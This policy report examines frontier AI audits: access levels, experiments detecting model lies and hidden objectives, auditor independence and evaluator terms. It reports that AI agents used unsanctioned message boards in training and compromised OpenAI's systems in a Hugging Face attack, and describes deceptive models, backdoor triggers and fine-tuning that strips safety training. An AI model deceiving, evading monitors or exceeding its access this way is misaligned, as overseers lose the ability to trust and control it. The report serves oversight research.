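| Black-box queries | Can testers get the model to write a working cyberattack? | Would some input they didn't try succeed where theirs failed? |
| Output probabilities | How likely is a harmful answer that the model rarely gives? | What makes the model give it? |
| Activations | Do lies and honest answers look different inside the model? | Will the same difference show up in other kinds of lie? |
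| Weights, with the right to fine-tune | What could a thief get the model to do after retraining it? | Did the company know about this ability? |
| Training data | Did the data include dangerous material, or the questions in the model's tests? | What can the model do as a result? |
| Documents and internal test results | What did the company test, find and decide? | Did staff follow the written procedure? |
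| Logs | What have the model and its users done? | What happened where nobody was recording? |
| Staff interviews | How do people make safety decisions in practice? | What have staff missed or chosen not to mention? |

Even a small increase in access can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing a "yes", and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An auditor who can see the output probabilities can read the 0.01% probability from a single query.

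### The argument that queries are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access, and some companies had lobbied against giving them more. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues' main objection is that a model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and an auditor making a million queries a second would need about four years to try them all. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the chance of a harmful answer.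 Searching this way is more efficient than guessing, though it may still miss the trigger.

Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Several studies have found that training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training. A black-box auditor who sees only refusals cannot tell how easily someone who stole the model could remove them. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can also correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

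Some of Casper and colleagues' evidence suggests that auditors can sometimes do their work without access to the weights. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. But an auditor who uses this method will find only the weaknesses that the models share.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by a practising auditor, argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever has to fix the problem should find its cause. The auditor uses all the available records of how a system treated real people. In the auditor's view, these records will show whether an algorithm treats Black patients badly, and its inner reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. This argument is persuasive for systems that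 make many recorded decisions with visible results. It is less persuasive for a frontier model, which has no such records before its release, or for a hazard such as help with biological weapons, which a regulator wants to know about before the first bad outcome.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when an auditor needs more. An auditor can query a model whatever its design, and Cen and Alur say the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer sends the auditor different answers from those it gives customers.

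### Trading access against data and computing power

Sarah Cen returned to the question two years later with an experiment. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts the auditor had, and how much computing power the auditor could use.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a small neural network called a probe. The probe received whatever an auditor would see at a given level of access and learned to answer the audit question from examples with known answers. Its size represented the auditor's computing power. The researchers trained probes 64 times at every combination of the three resources and scored them on cases not used in training. If two combinations gave the same score, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

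The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can be at most 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

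Access mattered little because an auditor can get the answer from the model's outputs alone. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, an auditor who counts approvals among 50 applicants from each group will typically misestimate the 20-point gap by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the typical error falls to about one point.

The second task was to catch a developer that sends false responses. For example, when an auditor asks about an applicant the model rejected, the developer might send back the model's response to a very similar applicant it accepted. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and used between 1 and 1,400 queries for each. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score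 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. The model computes its answer in a series of layers, and adding the activations of the layer nearest the output contributed another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The total of about 0.69 is well above chance but would still leave many substitutions undetected. The 0.50 score also shows a flaw in the guarantee that Cen and Alur gave for black-box results, since an auditor who sees only predictions cannot tell whether they are genuine.

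For the third task, the researchers tried to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They used existing transcripts in which each model judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Each model had roughly 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts, and the researchers trained the probes on 100 to 3,000 of them.

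| What the auditor sees | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies or output probabilities only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts therefore almost made up for the lack of activations. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can bargain, so that an auditor who cannot see a model's internals might ask for more data instead. Such a trade would not work in the second task, where no number of yes-or-no predictions could replace deeper access.

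The lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its normal one, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47. More training data often made these results slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies used in training. A regulator should therefore be cautious about a detector that developers have trained only on lies they ordered a model to tell.

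Even a good detector raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies, wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and examines 100,000 replies of which 100 are lies. It will flag 95 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

The experiment is a better guide to how to study audits than to how much access a frontier audit needs. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the third used open models and benchmark data. None tested for dangerous abilities or measured the value of fine-tuning, training data or company documents. Many of the plotted results also come from whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test cases, a choice a real auditor could not make.

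Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and others, in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to API access did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but it does not show whether the successful team needed the weights, the data or both.

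### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to three standards mentioned in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

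| Level and standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, and company statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
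| AL2, "state of the art" | Output probabilities, fine-tuning and the responses of safety filters | Detailed test methods and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Exceptional jumps in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

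Some outside evaluators have had less access than even AL1 requires. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week with each model, roughly a quarter of the time AL1 requires. Evaluators with so little time can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. However, they worked from public information, and the AI Office may interpret the Code differently than they do.

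Charnock and colleagues also write that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. They disagree with Goyal and colleagues less than this suggests, because they accept that seeing output probabilities could partly make up for a short test by reducing the number of samples an auditor needs. Their example of access that an auditor can't replace is white-box access, which helps to find backdoors. More queries improve estimates of what the outputs reveal, but they help little with something, such as a backdoor, that the outputs almost never show. A regulator should therefore decide which question an audit has to answer before letting a developer substitute one kind of access for another.

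Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not test for themselves whether the model would behave the same way again.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be right about one model and still mislead a regulator about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. The company may control its public model well but use a riskier one internally. It may relax a safety filter a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but its model weights badly. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend the audit from a single system to the whole company.

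| Level | What the auditor checks | Time | What the result supports | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through black-box queries, output probabilities and the model's written reasoning; some documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
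| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems with grey-box access; a sample of the company's own tests, which the auditor repeats; decisions, past incidents and staff accounts | Months at least | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models with white-box access; training data, computing records and any decision the auditor chooses | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
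| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A regulator can learn a good deal about a careless company from an AAL-2 audit, but generally needs an AAL-3 audit to detect a dishonest one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

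Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. An AAL-2 audit could cost a developer about as much as the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from demand for deeper audits, so a regulator may want a second opinion on the costs and the dates.

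The two sets of levels are easy to confuse because they use the same words differently. An AAL-1 audit includes output probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access and reserve for AL2. An audit report is much easier to interpret if it lists exactly what the auditor received, as Casper and colleagues recommended in 2024. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest also listing the number of queries the auditor made and the computing power it had.

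### What access costs and how to reduce the cost

Deeper access puts trade secrets at risk. Researchers have worked out some of the internal dimensions of closed models from their output probabilities, and a description of how a company selects its training data could help a rival more than those dimensions would. Auditors who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

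Personal data raises a different problem, because the people it concerns have no part in the agreement between auditor and developer. Logs can contain users' private conversations, and training data can include personal details that a model may repeat in response to certain prompts. An auditor who only wants to know how often a safeguard failed could work from a sample of logs with the names removed, but one investigating a particular incident may need the full record.

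Material held by auditors, like material held by government testers, can leak to attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safety training. Audits also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that they use standard terms so they don't have to negotiate every audit from scratch.

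Developers can reduce the security risks without limiting auditors to black-box queries. As in government testing, the weights can stay on the company's servers while the auditor runs white-box tests through an interface. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. Some results could still help someone reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want developers to have a procedure for challenging particular requests.

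When an interface is too restrictive, auditors can work at the developer's offices on computers that the company controls. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit facilities. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an advantage. A developer could likewise divide an audit so that no single auditor sees everything. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, can see more than most visitors, but their contracts determine what they may do with what they learn.

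The auditor also needs to keep its tests hidden from the developer. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually let each side keep its secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried them, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

If these protections are available, a developer has less excuse for refusing access altogether. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which they say auditors in other fields already do. They also propose that an independent body settle disputes. This applies the unravelling argument to audits by treating a refusal as bad news. But the auditor must be willing to put that conclusion in the report, which is harder when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

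## Who chooses the auditor, pays the bill and controls the report

An auditor hired by the company it examines can lose the client by reporting bad news. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep it for five years, so that the client is worth $1 million. If a critical report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, honesty costs the firm $500,000 on average. A falsely clean report costs it nothing unless somebody exposes the falsehood. Let *V* be the value of the client, *q* the added chance of losing it after a critical report, *d* the chance that a false report comes to light, and *R* what the firm then loses. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly if

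*qV* ≤ *dR*.

With a 5% chance of exposure, the firm must have at least $10 million to lose, and a small firm may not be worth that much. A regulator can help meet the condition by choosing the auditor itself, which brings *q* close to zero, or by checking the auditor's work, which raises *d*.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who doubt that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests can stay impartial. It also describes Strobl and Xia's comparison of the credit ratings that two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

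Reforms have mostly left this arrangement in place. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues tested a reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, and they knew of no earlier one anywhere.

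### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

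Even so, plants, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the figures.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a new system that ran in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire private auditors and randomly chose which would follow the new rules. For the chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

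In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year the colleges also checked a sample of ordinary audits, without telling the auditors or passing the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

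| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution at the end | Baseline for comparison | Lower by 0.21 standard deviations |

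Pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings are spread. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, and those plants could no longer rely on an auditor to hide their figures.

Under the ordinary system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

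The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each part needs the others. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can still take bribes. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins auditors business, which counteracts the checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, so better auditors did not stop plants from skipping audits.

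### What AI regulators could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million at the low end. At that price, auditing five frontier developers would cost $5 million a year, which a levy could raise with little burden on any developer.

But AI evaluators need access from developers as well as money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. For METR, *V* is the value of the next invitation, and a developer can end METR's work on unreleased models by not sending one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A central pool would therefore need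 to come with a legal right of access, so that evaluators did not depend on developers' goodwill.

Random assignment is harder for AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery might send a team that studies models' internal workings to review a company's incident records. New organisations are appearing, but many of their founders used to work for the developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who now leads the auditing institute AVERI, used to run policy research at OpenAI.

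Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer can help even when the pool is small. An evaluator gains from leniency only if the developer does the choosing, so most of the benefit comes from giving the choice to somebody else. The lottery mainly stops companies from lobbying whoever assigns the evaluators. A regulator can still choose when only two organisations can do a particular job. If there is only one, the regulator has no choice to make, but the developer can't shop around for a more lenient evaluator either.

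Repeat checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store a model and let a second team test exactly the same version, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. However, Gujarat's auditors and checkers used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants, whereas two teams looking for deceptive behaviour in a model may disagree because one is more skilled. A bonus for matching the other team's result would also encourage both to run the same obvious tests. Paying the second team for any confirmed problem that the first one missed might work better.

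Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a board that punished violations. Few comparable limits exist for AI models. An honest auditor may find that a model sometimes deceives its users, but the developer has less reason to fix this if no rule sets a limit on deception.

### OpenAI's terms for outsiders

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that its post needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. OpenAI has since let outsiders work on its premises under three sets of terms.

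After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

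OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to fix the problem.

The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they reported gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and by the end they had about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a report written after two days would have been much weaker.

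The investigators from METR and Redwood took no fee, but they used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had run on Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the risk in mind that it would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They therefore had a reason to preserve OpenAI's cooperation even though it was not paying them.

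A separate pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found some security weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

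On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are embedded evaluators, though their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
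- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Most auditors would have to disclose that a client had recently considered buying them.

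| | Hugging Face investigation | METR and Redwood pilot | Four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Payment | No fee; free use of a model | METR's policy is to take none | METR's policy is to take none |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | Agreed access to code, documents and staff | A separate agreement with each assessor |
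| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, at the investigators' request | Some technical staff | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others |
| Redaction | By OpenAI; investigators could flag important gaps | By OpenAI; no independent disclosure of redactions | By OpenAI; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that, as recently as the 5th, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had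 progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer's pilot did not follow that practice, although METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

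Anthropic's distinction may affect its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could approve its reports. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, so Faculty's owner has an interest in Anthropic's success beyond any fee for the evaluation. In September, Anthropic said that Faculty's access and how it would report its findings were still under discussion.

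The companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A description of how OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack might help a rival, but it might also explain why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI redacted some of that description from the investigators' report.

A redaction does less harm when readers know about it, because they can ask why the developer made it and assume the worst if the answer is poor. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

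Apollo has a similar arrangement for what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it confirmed the fact independently or OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal.

Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but tie each team's work to a single company. With so few qualified teams, some developers might find none available. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter by evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

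### "Employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence.

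Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's control over the teams and their interviews, and to the different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but one of its main points comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

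OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* supports part of this, reporting that Apollo will get relevant code, data and training results, and can query unfinished versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

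OpenAI's program is worth having because Apollo will see far more than outside testers usually do. It still falls short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI must approve the staff Apollo questions, while employees can question each other without such approval. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also saw the program as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals involved sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

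Embedded evaluators gain access partly by accepting such terms. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. A regulator could use the outside auditors to check any of the embedded evaluators' findings that show up in a model's public behaviour.

### Checking a company against its own rules

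According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework, but a company can pass by promising very little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it perfectly.

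More organisations can do this kind of review, because checking whether the right committee approved a release, or whether staff ran a promised test, takes auditing experience more than an ability to find hidden flaws in a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest that one of the Big Four accounting firms could do a basic review, with an evaluation firm or other experts joining it for a deeper one. With a larger pool, a regulator could assign reviewers much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Large accounting and consulting firms have their own conflicts of interest, though, because they often sell other services to the companies they examine. American law restricts this for financial audits, and a law on AI audits could do the same.

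Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review, in which the reviewer looks at public documents and organisation charts and the company announces only that a review took place. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this announcement, since a company that failed the review could make it too. In the "comprehensive" version, which takes place every year, the reviewer interviews staff and examines technical systems, and the review ends with a public summary. The company would also delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

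Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people work more carefully when they know someone will check. Employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, but they may also censor themselves, depending on who reads the reviewer's notes. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to such reviews, but under a voluntary commitment the company still hires the reviewer.

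### What the audit laws change

A law can require audits without removing the auditor's conflict of interest. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but employers or their suppliers hire the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to be audited, while the laws of California and New York do not. Compulsory audits give auditors steady work, but the requirement does not by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors.

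California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. Developers would choose their certifier from the approved organisations. In Gujarat's ordinary system, plants also chose their own certified auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Protection from lawsuits could make lenient certifiers even more attractive to developers, unless the Attorney General quickly removed them.

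AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In the earlier condition, this would raise *d*, because complaints would be easier to make, and *R*, because an auditor would have a registration to lose. It would not change *q*, because the company would still appoint and pay the auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. According to Reuters, the one-page document gives no details of how the evaluations should work, so it does not change who appoints or pays the evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore choose its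 own evaluators and still claim to be honouring the accord.

Goyal and colleagues mention that proposed federal legislation would also require audits of frontier developers. Whether the FRONTIER Act or any other federal bill makes auditors more independent will depend on its final rules for appointing and paying them.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the Gujarat system. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can demand access for them, so they don't need to please the developer to get it. But the Commission has to find those experts among the same few organisations, some of which will want the developer to invite them in future.

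## Licensing tests when the applicant knows more than the examiner

Even an independent examiner can approve a bad model, because a test only samples what the model does. A licensing test is a test that a system must pass before anyone may sell or use it, and a false pass is the approval of a system that does not meet the standard. The EU and the United States test some frontier models but do not require them to pass before release. Medicines have needed approval for decades, so most research on licensing tests uses drugs as its example. This research starts from the fact that companies choose which products to submit and usually know more about them than the regulator does.

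### When a bad product is worth submitting

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to the approval of 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to gain 5% of that, or $5 million, which is half the cost of the trial, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $50 million, so it applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, although the test's accuracy has not changed.

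Let *a* be the false-pass rate, *V* the value of approval and *C* the cost of applying. A company with a bad product gains nothing by applying if *aV* ≤ *C*, so the regulator needs

*a* ≤ *C* / *V*.

If an application costs $50 million, the limit on the false-pass rate is 5% when approval is worth $1 billion and 0.5% when it is worth $10 billion. Repeated applications don't change this as long as each one costs the full amount. At a false-pass rate of 5%, a company needs 20 attempts on average to get a bad product approved, which would cost $1 billion, the full value of the approval.

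The condition that companies can't profit from submitting bad products matters most when the regulator has no idea how many such products exist. If companies can profit from submitting them, and nearly all the available products are bad, nearly all approvals will be bad too. If they can't, the worst outcome is that nobody applies. Bates and colleagues prove that the schemes that do best in the worst case are therefore exactly those that meet the condition.

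They also calculate how much a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
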